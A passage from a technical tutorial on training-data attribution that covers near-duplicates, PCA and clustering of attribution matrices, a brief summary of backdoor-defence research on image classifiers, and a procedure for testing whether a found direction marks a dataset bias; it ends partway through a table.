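The search requires retraining for every target. Adding up the highest weights until they exceed the margin avoids this retraining, and it gave numbers that correlated strongly with the retraining results. Park and colleagues found that TRAK scores from 100 models guided the search about as well as datamodels from 50,000 models.

The size of the data support affects how much a short list can explain. If a prediction depends on 30 images, someone can look at all of them and consider whether the model should depend on them. If the prediction stays the same after its 1,280 highest-scoring images are removed, the top ten are examples of what helps, but they don't account for the prediction.

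Relabelling training images flips predictions more easily than removing them. For the same 300 targets, Ilyas and colleagues kept the high-weight images in the training set but gave them the wrong label that the models found most plausible for the target. Relabelling 35 images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the targets. Each wrong label removes an example of the right class and adds one to the wrong class. The figure of 35 therefore measures how vulnerable a prediction is to bad labels, but it doesn't show that the original prediction needed those images.

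### How the list changes with the share of data kept

The share of the training set used to train each comparison model also affects which images rank highest. Smaller subsets raise the scores of images that can substitute for one another, like the two near-identical photographs earlier. Smaller subsets therefore suit typical targets, such as Ilyas and colleagues' example of a plane against a blue sky, where the prediction depends on a large group of similar images.

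An unusual image that the model gets right because of only a few training images calls for large subsets instead. Small subsets leave out so much other data that those few images are hard to single out.

For one CIFAR-10 target, datamodels fitted on subsets containing 10% of the training set found a set of near-duplicates that those fitted on 50% subsets missed. For other targets, the reverse happened. The pattern was clearer in a simulation with a linear model and overlapping groups of examples, where datamodels fitted on larger subsets were better at predicting the effect of removing small groups, and those fitted on smaller subsets were better with large groups.

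Making lists at two different shares is worthwhile if the computing budget allows. An image near the top of both lists is a safer finding than one that appears in only one. An image that appears only at the smaller share may belong to a large group of interchangeable images.

Training on a very small share of the data produces a less accurate model to explain. The CIFAR-10 networks were 93.0% accurate when trained on all the data, 89.6% on half and 71.6% on a tenth. For Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has learned a pattern present in thousands of images, which favours a smaller share. But a tenth of the data would contain very few waterbirds over land, so half is a reasonable compromise.

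### Near-duplicates

Some test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, and attribution is a good way to find them. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowd workers CIFAR-10 test images, each next to ten training images with large datamodel weights. The workers marked any training image that showed the exact same object, such as a shifted copy of the photograph or the same car from another angle. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers who saw the image agreed on a match.

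The same approach worked on satellite images, where map coordinates show which images were taken near each other. The ten images with the highest datamodel weights included more of the images taken nearby than the ten nearest neighbours in a network's features did.

When a target shares a scene with a training image, the model may predict it correctly simply because it has seen the scene before. Such targets provide little evidence of how the model handles new scenes, so auditors should set them aside before looking for general patterns.

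Near-duplicates within the training set also break the assumption that effects add up. Suppose ten training images are nearly identical and the model's output on the target is s/(s + 1), where s is the number of those images in the training set. (A ridge regression on ten identical examples behaves this way.) With all ten images, the output is 0.909. Without one of them it is 0.900, so each image has a leave-one-out effect of 0.009, and the ten effects add up to 0.09. Removing all ten lowers the output by 0.91, ten times that sum.

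Averaging over random subsets changes the scores but doesn't correct their sum. The table gives each image's average effect in this example for subsets that keep different shares of the data.

| Share of data kept | Score of each image | Sum of the ten scores | Effect of removing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
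| 20% | 0.154 | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 2.75 | 0.91 |

At 50% the sum is less than half the true effect, and at 10% it is three times too large. Some share between 20% and 50% would give the right total for this example, but the right share depends on the number of duplicates, which varies from target to target.

Effects are usually closer to additive in real training sets than in this example, where the images are perfect substitutes. When Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their datamodels' predictions still correlated strongly with the results, though with more scatter. They also cite a 2019 finding by Koh and others that influence functions are useful for estimating the effects of removing groups of training examples from logistic regression. But a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right, so claiming that a cluster of similar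 images had a joint effect of a certain size requires retraining without the cluster.

Duplicates also make the list itself less informative. Tailor and colleagues note that finding the most influential set of a given size would mean comparing every possible set. Additivity reduces the problem to taking the top of the list, but the top may then consist of copies of one image. Their method instead chooses training examples one at a time and discounts what the earlier choices already cover. If φ(x) is the target's compressed gradient and φ(z) a training example's, the simplest version chooses the z with the largest value of

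(φ(z)ᵀr)², where r = (I + (1/σ²) Σ φ(c)φ(c)ᵀ)⁻¹ φ(x).

The sum runs over the examples c chosen so far, and σ² is a noise setting that controls how strongly they count.

Suppose σ² is 1 and the target's gradient is (1, 0.8). Images A and B have the gradient (1, 0), and image C has (0, 1). At the start, A and B score 1 and C scores 0.64. After the method selects A, r becomes (0.5, 0.8), so B's score drops to 0.25 and C's stays at 0.64. The method therefore returns A and C, while an ordinary ranking would return A and B.

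A list of A and C is better for seeing the different kinds of training data behind a prediction, but worse for deleting that data, because B would remain and could have the same effect as A. Squaring also discards the sign, so the list doesn't distinguish examples that helped from examples that hurt.

Tailor and colleagues also have a version that scores a set by how much uncertainty about the target its removal would add. This is closer to what deletion requires, but choosing examples one at a time is then not guaranteed to find a good set. If two examples are duplicates, removing only one adds little uncertainty, so neither looks worth removing until the other is gone. A simple precaution is to group near-duplicates by feature similarity before reading the list and treat each group as a single entry.

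### Influence is not supporting evidence

The fact-tracing experiment by Park and colleagues shows that a text can influence a prediction without being its source. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, to fill in a name hidden in short texts. They then looked at questions that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning.

Methods score well on the benchmark if they rank the texts that state each of these facts near the top, on the assumption that the model learned the facts from those texts. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct text, so a method that always put a correct text first would score 1. The BM25 search formula scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

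In the retraining test described earlier, removing the texts selected with TRAK did nearly three times as much damage as removing the texts that state the facts, averaged over 50 questions and eight models. If the benchmark's assumption were right, removing the fact-stating texts should have done the most damage.

Park and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some annotations may be wrong, though the researchers doubt that errors account for so large a difference. The model may also combine facts from different texts. For example, a text placing the largest pyramid in Giza and another placing Giza in Egypt together answer the question of which country has the largest pyramid. Or the model may learn from the form of a sentence. A text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

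Alternatively, mT5 may have partly learned some of these facts from the large amount of text it had already trained on, and fine-tuning may mainly have trained it to answer questions about them. Texts with the right form would then matter more than texts with the right content.

Whichever explanation is right, finding texts that support a statement is a different task from finding texts that caused the model to make it. A sentence about Bulgaria isn't evidence for a claim about Korea, even if it strongly influenced the answer. A search engine is better for checking whether an answer is true. Attribution is more useful for finding which training data to change if the model keeps giving a wrong answer.

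### Which feature of the examples mattered

The scores don't show which shared feature of the top-ranked images mattered, but a person looking through the images might notice it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice a feature they don't already suspect.

The researchers planted a signal in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. In one task, estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, the signal marked the images of children before puberty. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers then added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the signal's class, they counted the model as relying on the signal. A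 normal model had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

The researchers ranked training examples with influence functions, then compared how many of the top-ranked examples came from the target's class. When the target contained the signal, the list from a model that relied on it included more training images with the signal. When the target didn't contain the signal, the test detected no difference between that model's lists and a normal model's. An engineer who has never thought about hospital tags, and who examines X-rays without them, would get no warning. But the class count doesn't reflect what the listed images look like, so it can't show whether a person would spot the tag.

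A study with 200 participants is better evidence on that point. About half had trained a machine learning model. All participants looked at explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, model relies on signal | Warning, normal model | Warning, model relies on signal |
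|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap of the input (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw influential training images gave a median rating of 3 in every condition. The images seem to have made unwarned participants more cautious about both models without helping them tell the two apart. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants clearly rejected the flawed model only when they had both the warning and the concept scores. These scores come from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance, so someone has to suspect the feature first.

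The study used influence functions, which do badly on neural networks in most retraining tests. A more accurate method such as TRAK might rank more of the relevant images at the top. It would probably still do little to reveal the bias when the target lacks the suspected feature, since the feature then has less to do with the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing targets that contain the feature. For Waterbirds, this means comparing the list for a mallard on a lake with the list for the same mallard in a forest.

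*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their negative conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown signals, and argues that some may be effective.

Another response is to combine attribution to training examples with attribution to parts of an image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) links a prediction to regions of the training images. A heatmap of the target image alone doesn't show where in the training data the model learned a feature. Researchers had already tried combining the two kinds of attribution for text, to find artifacts (accidental patterns that give away the label). Images are harder because they have no obvious units like the words in a sentence.

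In a linear model, a score is easy to divide between features. Suppose two numbers describe each image, one for the bird and one for the background, and the score between a target image and a training image is the product of their bird numbers plus the product of their background numbers. If both images have the numbers (1, 2), the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the background accounts for 4 of it. For a neural network, one can compute how fast the score changes as each pixel of the training image changes, and display the result as a heatmap.

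Such a heatmap could show that the lakes in the top-ranked images matter more than the birds. It could also mislead, as ordinary heatmaps did in tests by Adebayo and colleagues. They compared heatmaps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly for models that ignored it as for models that relied on it. Average similarity to the ideal map, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across heatmap methods for models that ignored the tag, and from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background.

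A highlighted region is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. If the heatmaps for a mallard's top-ranked training images highlight the lakes, researchers could paste the birds from those images onto forest backgrounds, retrain several models and measure how far the mallard's margin falls. For comparison, they could keep the lakes and replace the birds with other waterbirds. If the margin falls much further when the lakes are removed, the background was the feature that mattered.

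## Finding directions in many predictions' scores at once

One mallard's list may be full of lakes because the model relies on backgrounds, or because that mallard happens to resemble a few lake photographs in other ways. If hundreds of waterbirds gain from the same lake photographs and hundreds of others don't, coincidence is a much less likely explanation. Each column of the attribution matrix stands for one training example, so it's easy to compare targets by their rows. Rows are similar when their targets depend on the same training examples, even if the targets look quite different, and have an inner product of zero when their targets depend on entirely separate examples.

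Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat each row as a description of its target and call it a datamodel embedding. Researchers more often describe an image by the activity in a network's last hidden layer, but the meaning of those numbers changes from one trained network to the next. Each column of an attribution matrix corresponds to the same training example across networks, as long as the training set stays the same.

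### Principal component analysis

With 4,795 training images, each row is a point in a space of 4,795 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. A direction v is a list of weights, one per training example, whose squares add up to 1. The projection of a target x onto v is

τ(x)ᵀv = Σᵢ τ(x)ᵢ vᵢ,

which multiplies each of the target's attribution scores by the matching weight and adds up the results. A target has a large positive projection if the training examples with positive weights help it, or if those with negative weights hurt it.

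The first principal component is the direction along which the projections have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Subtracting the average row from every row (centring) gives a matrix A. With m targets, the components are the eigenvectors of AᵀA/m, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. An attribution direction is a principal component of an attribution matrix.

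*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) shows that a projection can also be interpreted in terms of training. Suppose each training example i enters a random subset with probability 1/2, and we change that probability to (1 + vᵢ)/2. If the scores add up exactly, the target's expected output changes by half its projection onto v. Without centring, the top direction is therefore the change in sampling that moves the targets' outputs the most. Centring instead gives the change that moves the outputs furthest apart, which is closer to what an audit for dataset bias needs.

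### The procedure

1. Choose the targets, usually held-out images of one class.
2. Stack their attribution vectors, one row per target.
3. Divide each row by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared scores.
4. Subtract the average row.
5. Compute the components and the share of variance each explains.
6. Project every target onto the first few components.
7. Look at the targets with the highest and lowest projections, next to random images of the same class.
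8. List the training examples with the largest positive and negative weights.

In Python, steps 3 to 6 take a few lines, where T is the stacked matrix:

```python
R = T / np.linalg.norm(T, axis=1, keepdims=True)    # step 3
A = R - R.mean(axis=0)                              # step 4
U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(A, full_matrices=False)    # step 5
share = s**2 / np.sum(s**2)
projections = A @ Vt[:10].T                         # step 6
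```

The singular value decomposition gives the same components as the eigenvectors without building a square matrix with a row for every training example. A component's sign is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same line, so "high" and "low" may swap between runs.

Jain and colleagues run PCA separately for each class. With all the classes together, the leading directions are likely to separate classes, such as cats from trucks, since most of a target's positive scores are for training images in its own class. Held-out images are better targets than training images because a training image usually has a large effect on its own prediction, and that one score could dominate its row. Ilyas and colleagues used training images as targets, but fitted each one's datamodel only to models trained without it.

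Dividing each target's row of scores by its length prevents targets with large scores from determining the result. It also makes the choice between tracking loss and tracking margin matter less. For a single model, the gradient of a target's loss is the gradient of its margin multiplied by −(1 − p), so switching from margin to loss multiplies the target's row by −0.9 if p = 0.1 and by −0.01 if p = 0.99. Scaling the rows to unit length removes this difference in size and leaves only the change of sign. But a target with only tiny scores, which may be mostly noise, then counts as much as any other.

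### A worked example with four fish

ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. When Jain and colleagues applied PCA to TRAK scores for this class, the images at the two ends of the first component differed in whether they showed a person. A small made-up version of this case shows how the settings affect the result.

| Target | Training photo 1 (person) | Training photo 2 (person) | Training photo 3 (no person) | Training photo 4 (no person) |
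|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish held by a person, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish held by a person, B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish alone, C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fish alone, D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without scaling or centring, the two obvious candidates are (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. A and B each have a projection of 6/√2 = 4.24 onto the direction with people, so its squared projections add up to 36. C and D each have a projection of 2.83 onto the direction without people, for a total of 16. The direction with people ranks first only because its scores are larger.

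Centring subtracts the average row, (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1). The rows for A and B become (1.5, 1.5, −1, −1), and those for C and D become (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 1). All four points lie on one line, so a single direction explains all the variance. Each centred row has length √6.5 ≈ 2.55, which is also the size of its projection onto that direction.

| Scaling | Centring | Top direction | Projections of A, B, C, D |
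|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 4.24, 4.24, 0, 0 |
| None | Yes | (0.59, 0.59, −0.39, −0.39) | 2.55, 2.55, −2.55, −2.55 |
| Unit length | No | Undefined, because two directions tie | Depend on how the software breaks the tie |
| Unit length | Yes | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 |

The tie occurs because scaling makes the two pairs of fish equally strong. Any mixture of the two directions then does equally well, including (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All four targets have a projection of 0.71 onto that mixture, so it doesn't distinguish fish with people from fish without them.

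An exact tie is unlikely in real data, but a related problem is common. Suppose a fifth training photo, an especially clear picture of a tench, scores 5 for every target. Without scaling or centring, the top direction mostly reflects what all the targets share, and the projections are 6.2, 6.2, 5.1 and 5.1. Centring reduces the fifth photo's scores to zero, so the projections are ±2.55, as before.

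The safest default is therefore to scale the rows, then centre them, and to report both steps with any direction. Ilyas and colleagues state that they scale each row to unit length, as do Shah and colleagues. Jain and colleagues don't mention scaling or centring in their method description. Software functions for PCA usually centre automatically, but a plain singular value decomposition does not, so two people following the same description could get different top directions.

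Centring also makes the weights easy to misread, because a centred direction shows only which training examples help one end more than the other. Photos 3 and 4 have negative weights but don't hurt predictions for fish held by people, since their original scores for A and B are zero. Averaging an example's original scores separately over the targets at each end shows whether it helps one end and hurts the other.

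### Small groups give weak components

Group size also affects the order of the components. If a share p of the targets has one row and the rest have another, the variance along the line between the two rows is p(1 − p)d², where d is the distance between them. The variance is 0.25d² when the groups are the same size and about a fifth of that, 0.048d², when the smaller group makes up 5% of the targets.

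For Waterbirds, this is a reason to take targets from the test set, where half the waterbirds appear over land. Only about 5% of the waterbirds held out from the training set do, so other differences could easily rank above the difference in background.

Someone looking for an unknown bias can't balance groups they haven't identified, but a rare group is still recognisable in the projections. If the group makes up 5% of the targets, its members lie 0.95d from the average and the rest only 0.05d, so one end of the component shows the rare group and the other shows what look like ordinary members of the class.

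### What the CIFAR-10 components look like

Ilyas and colleagues ran PCA on the datamodels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using models trained on random halves of the data. They then projected the training images and the 10,000 test images onto the components and looked at the images at the extremes of each component.

Images with high projections onto the same component shared a visible feature, such as a pose combined with a colour scheme. The test images had the same feature as the training images, although PCA had used only the training images. The two ends of a component showed either different classes with a common feature or the same class with and without it. Even the 76th component, picked at random from the first 100, had these properties. The researchers judged the similarity by eye, and people are good at finding something in common among a few pictures. The agreement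 between training and test images is better evidence, because a pattern that came only from noise in the training images' scores would be unlikely to reappear in the test images.

The first 500 components explain only 50% of the variance, so no small set of directions summarises the matrix. That is still far more than in a random cloud, where 500 of 50,000 directions would explain about 1%. By contrast, ten components explain most of the variance in the activity of a network's last hidden layer (90% according to the paper's main text, 95% according to its appendix). When the researchers repeated the visual check on that layer, components after the tenth were less coherent and less consistent between training and test images.

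Ilyas and colleagues take the difference as a sign that attribution vectors describe an image more richly. They may be right, but the comparison is biased towards this conclusion. The hidden layer they used has 512 numbers per image, while an attribution vector has 50,000. A network that only has to separate ten classes can also be expected to arrange its last layer along about ten directions. Errors in the estimated scores also add some variance in every direction, so part of the apparent richness could be noise.

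### Removing the training images behind a component

To check whether the components reflect how models behave, Ilyas and colleagues picked three at random from the first 50. For each, they removed the training images with the most positive weights, trained new models, and measured the average change in margin for three sets of test images: the 100 with the highest projections, the 100 with the lowest, and all 10,000. They then did the same for the most negative weights.

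| Training images removed | 100 targets with the highest projections | 100 targets with the lowest projections | All 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the most positive weights | Margin falls | Margin rises | Almost no change |
| Those with the most negative weights | Margin rises | Margin falls | Almost no change |

The changes grew as the researchers removed more images. The datamodels also predicted the sizes of the changes accurately in a comparison that measured each effect with 20 retrainings.

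Having less data can't alone explain these results, since the same removal moved the two ends in opposite directions. For these three components, unlike in the fish example, the training images at one end of the weights help some targets and hurt others. We would expect this if the scores are accurate, because a target gets a high projection by having positive scores for the positively weighted images. The test therefore provides more evidence about the scores than about PCA.

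Ilyas and colleagues also conclude from the last column that different components have largely separate effects on predictions. But that column is an average over the whole test set, in which gains and losses can cancel. A more direct test would remove the training images behind one component and measure how predictions change for the targets at the ends of another.

Like the list for a single target, the test also doesn't show which shared feature of the images mattered.

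### How many components to read

When the first few components explain similar amounts of variance, their order means little and each one can change a lot with small changes in the data. Suppose two directions have variances of 2.0 and 1.9, and noise adds a covariance of 0.1 between them. The angle θ by which the top component turns satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (2.0 − 1.9) = 2,

so it turns by about 32 degrees and becomes a mixture of the two. With variances of 2.0 and 1.0, the same noise would turn it by only 6 degrees. The tie in the fish example is the extreme case, where no noise is needed.

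In published examples, the useful component is not always the first. On Living17, a set of ImageNet images of 17 kinds of organism, Shah and colleagues removed from one training procedure's scores the part shared with another's, then analysed the second and fifth components of the remainder. Jain and colleagues found recognisable splits in the first component for several ImageNet classes, including one between cooked and uncooked cauliflowers, and they also use the top component to assign images to groups automatically. For MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they instead inspected the components and chose one that separated examples with and without negation. They already knew that negation was the spurious feature in that dataset, and an auditor who didn't might have passed over the component.

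Reading the first five or ten components is therefore better than reading only one. To decide how many to read, an auditor can use parallel analysis. This means shuffling the entries of each column of the matrix across targets, which destroys any pattern the targets share, and running PCA on the result. Components that explain no more variance than their shuffled counterparts are probably noise.

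Looking at more components also creates more chances to see a pattern that isn't there. It helps to decide in advance how many to examine, and to mix the extreme images with random ones from the same class. If a colleague who hasn't been told which images are extreme can't separate the two sets, the pattern is probably too weak to pursue.

PCA has another limitation here, which adding components doesn't fix. Every component must be at right angles to the earlier ones, but two real features may depend on overlapping training examples. If many of the lake photographs were also taken at sunset, the components may mix lakes and sunsets instead of showing one feature each.

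### Whether the directions are stable

A direction that changes with the random seed isn't a property of the dataset. Shah and colleagues found some evidence of stability on Waterbirds, where they fitted one set of datamodels to 5,000 trained models and another to 50,000. The average cosine similarity between a target's two rows was above 0.9, where 1 means the rows point the same way. The first ten components from each set also explained similar amounts of variance in the other set.

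Neither result shows that the first component stayed the same. The second result is also weaker than it may seem, because ten components can become mixtures of one another and still together explain the same variance.

The choice of targets can also change the directions. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues dropped all the test images on which two training procedures usually gave different predictions, then recomputed six directions that distinguished the procedures. Five had a cosine similarity of at least 0.977 with the originals. The sixth, from Waterbirds, had a similarity of 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees.

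These experiments all used datamodels, so they don't show that TRAK would find the same directions. TRAK and datamodel scores for individual training images agreed only weakly on CIFAR-10. Directions may agree better because they combine the scores of many targets, which averages out some of the noise. However, errors that affect all the targets in the same way would remain.

An auditor using TRAK can check stability without any new theory:

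1. Split the trained models into two sets that share no seeds or subsets, and compute an attribution matrix from each.
2. Run PCA on both matrices with the same settings.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each component from one set and each from the other, ignoring the sign.
4. Correlate the targets' projections onto the components that match best.

With 4,795 training images, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so even 0.3 is far above chance. But a similarity of 0.3 leaves most of the weights unexplained, so it would be unwise to name particular training images on that basis. The projections may agree much better than the weights, in which case the grouping of targets is reliable even though the list of training examples behind it isn't.

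If no component has a clear match, the first five may still span the same space. The sum of the 25 squared cosine similarities between the two sets of five, divided by 5, measures this overlap. It is 1 if the two spaces are identical and about 0.001 if they are unrelated. If the overlap is high but the individual matches are poor, the components have similar variances and have mixed, so it makes more sense to group the targets by all five projections together.

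### Clustering the rows instead

Clustering divides the targets into groups directly, without looking for directions first. Ilyas and colleagues used spectral clustering, which starts by measuring the similarity between each pair of rows a and b as

exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the fish example, with unit-length rows and σ = 1, the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.37 between a fish with a person and one without. The algorithm treats these numbers as the strengths of links in a network and cuts it into groups so that the links between groups are weak. It separates the two pairs even without centring, where the top component was undefined.

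For CIFAR-10, the researchers clustered each class separately, using datamodels from models trained on 20% of the data. They divided each class's 1,000 test images into 100 clusters, so a cluster contains ten images on average. Within each cluster they present, the images share distinctive visual features. However, they chose the tightest clusters, so these examples don't show how coherent a typical cluster is.

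*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) avoids building the attribution matrix. It compresses each example's gradient into a short vector, so that the inner product of two vectors approximates the influence of one example on the other. Targets with similar vectors must then have similar rows in the matrix. The k-means algorithm groups the vectors around a chosen number of centres. Scaling the centres to equal length at each step improved the results, perhaps because it reduced the effect of outliers.

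InfEmbed did better than earlier methods on two benchmarks for finding groups of images that a model gets wrong. In one version, the user sets a minimum cluster size and a maximum accuracy, for example at least 25 images with accuracy below 40%, instead of choosing the number of clusters. The method keeps splitting clusters until it finds some that meet both conditions or the clusters become too small.

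InfEmbed tracks the loss, which makes it better suited to finding errors than to finding shared dependence in general. With only the last layer's gradients, the similarity of two examples is the similarity of their features multiplied by the similarity of their prediction errors. Images that the model classifies correctly with high confidence have almost no error, so their vectors are all close to zero and tend to fall into the same cluster. Waterbirds that the model gets right because of the lake could therefore be hard to distinguish from those it gets right because of the bird.

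Clusters are easier to describe than directions, and an unusual group can get its own cluster even if it is too small to produce a leading component. But each target belongs to only one cluster, while it can project strongly onto several directions. For example, a photograph of a yellow bird next to a lake might be grouped with the yellow birds or with the lakes. Clustering also gives no weights for the training examples. You can get something similar by subtracting the class's average row from the cluster's average row and looking for the training examples with the largest differences.

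Another alternative does not require directions to be at right angles. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses dictionary learning, which represents each training example's gradient as a combination of a few patterns from a larger collection. Of the 500 patterns it learned from a language model's gradients, some corresponded to recognisable tasks, such as arithmetic and trivia questions. The method needs no targets, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it groups training examples by their gradients rather than grouping predictions by the training data they depend on.

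## Testing whether a direction marks a bias

If a model recognises waterbirds on lakes by the water and waterbirds in forests by their shape, its predictions for the two groups should depend on different training images. The groups' rows in the attribution matrix will then differ consistently, and PCA is good at finding such differences. It is therefore reasonable to look for biases among the directions PCA finds, especially since nobody has to label the backgrounds or suspect them beforehand.

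A direction found by PCA doesn't necessarily mark a bias. Two groups of targets can depend on different training data for many other reasons, and PCA doesn't rank directions by how harmful they are.

### Why a large component may be harmless

A split adds q(1−q)d² to the variance, where q is the smaller group's share of the targets and d is the distance between the two groups' average rows (see the previous section). The table compares two invented splits among waterbirds.

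| Split | Smaller group's share q | Distance d | Variance added | Error rate in smaller group | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying or perched | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| Over land or over water | 5% | 3 | 0.43 | 40% | 5% |

The harmless split ranks first, even though the harmful split separates its groups more widely. The harmful split would rank first only if the birds over land made up about 13% of the targets, or were 4.6 from the rest instead of 3.

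Scaling the rows to unit length puts small groups at a further disadvantage because the averages of two groups can then be at most 2 apart. At that distance, a group with 5% of the targets adds only 0.19 to the variance. Two equal groups add more than that once their averages are 0.88 apart.

PCA does not use the last two columns of the table. Attribution scores are differences between margins, so if the target's margin were 3 lower in every retrained model, the prediction might become wrong but the scores would stay the same. Identifying harm therefore requires information beyond the scores.

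A bias can also exist without producing a direction. If every test photograph of a spider includes a web, the model's predictions for those photographs all depend on webs in much the same way, and centring removes what they share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that InfEmbed, their clustering method, has a similar limitation, because the images it examines must include the kind of error the user wants to find.

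### Other causes of a direction

Some directions reflect features the model should use. For instance, cooked and raw cauliflowers look different, and a good classifier has to learn both.

Wrong labels can also make a group stand out. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a model that sorts news articles into four topics. In one cluster of 139 articles, the model got only 3% right. Nearly all were labeled "science and technology", but the model nearly always answered "business". The labels may be wrong, since one article was about Intel's quarterly profits and another was about Google's competition with Microsoft. Another cluster looks like a spurious correlation instead. It had 45 business articles, and the model classified all of them as world news, perhaps because they named countries.

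Near-duplicates are a third possibility. If many targets show the same scene as a few training photographs, those photographs can dominate the targets' rows and create a separate direction.

One cause can also affect images that look unrelated. Wang and colleagues found a cluster of ImageNet errors that consisted mostly of vine snakes and analog clocks. The training images that most harmed predictions on this cluster all contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. The misclassified images alone would probably have looked like a mixture of unrelated errors. It therefore helps to look at the training examples as well as the targets before deciding what a direction represents.

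### Planted features and natural ones

Security research has a similar problem. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to a small part of the training set and usually changes the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained model then predicts that class when the trigger is added to a new image. Many defences try to find the altered images by looking for outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that this can't work in general, because nothing in the data distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about what natural data look like.

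They support this with examples rather than a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cats. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and still correctly labelled, but adding a hat to an image from another class pushed a model trained on them towards "cat". In another, they left the training set unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports small patches that act as triggers in models trained on clean data.

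The same argument applies to spurious correlations. Whether a hat should count as evidence for a cat depends on where people will use the model and what they want from it. The training images don't contain that information, and no analysis of an attribution matrix can supply it.

Khaddaj and colleagues replace the search for outliers with an explicit assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the average rise in the model's output on images with the feature when one more such image enters the training set. Datamodel scores give an estimate for any candidate group of p images among n:

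strength ≈ average over targets x in the group of [ (1/p) Σ_{i in group} τ(x)ᵢ − (1/(n−p)) Σ_{i outside} τ(x)ᵢ ].

A group is strong if its members help one another much more than other training images help them. To find such groups, the researchers start with a random group and swap images in and out as long as the group's estimated strength increases. They repeat this 1,000 times for each group size and flag the images that appear most often.

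They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, removing the highest-scoring 10% of training images (20% in one case) and retraining. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to at least 83% in every case. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, since most of the removed images had not been tampered with. An existing defence did slightly better on six attacks and worse on the other two.

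The assumption failed in one experiment, where 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The estimated strengths barely separated altered images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 60.9%. AUROC is the probability that a random altered image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The models were trained on half of the training set, which contained so many triggers that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training the models on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

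Thousands of Waterbirds training images link the background to the label, so a model could rely heavily on the background even if no single image has a noticeable effect. A natural bias also need not be the strongest feature, unlike an attack's trigger, which must be strong for the attack to succeed. A dataset can contain a weak harmful correlation alongside many strong useful ones.

### A test procedure

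Testing a direction means getting from a set of images to a named feature, then finding out whether the model relies on that feature and whether this leads to errors. I would do it in this order:

1. **Describe the extremes.** Look at the targets and training examples at each end of the direction, as in the PCA procedure.
2. **Name a candidate feature.** Write it down precisely enough that someone else could sort new images by it.
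3. **Edit new images.** Add the feature to images that lack it, at several strengths, and remove it where possible. Measure the change in the model's output.
4. **Compare with controls.** Make an edit of the same size without the feature, such as a grey patch instead of a yellow one, and repeat both edits with several trained models.
5. **Measure errors by group.** Collect images that played no part in finding the direction, sort them by the feature, and compare error rates within each class.
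6. **Retrain.** Weaken the link between feature and label in the training set without changing its size, and see whether the effect of the edit and the difference in errors both shrink.

Editing tests whether the model relies on the feature, while error rates show which images it gets wrong. The table shows that the two methods can lead to different conclusions.

| Does the edit change predictions? | Does the group have more errors? | Likely explanation |
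|---|---|---|
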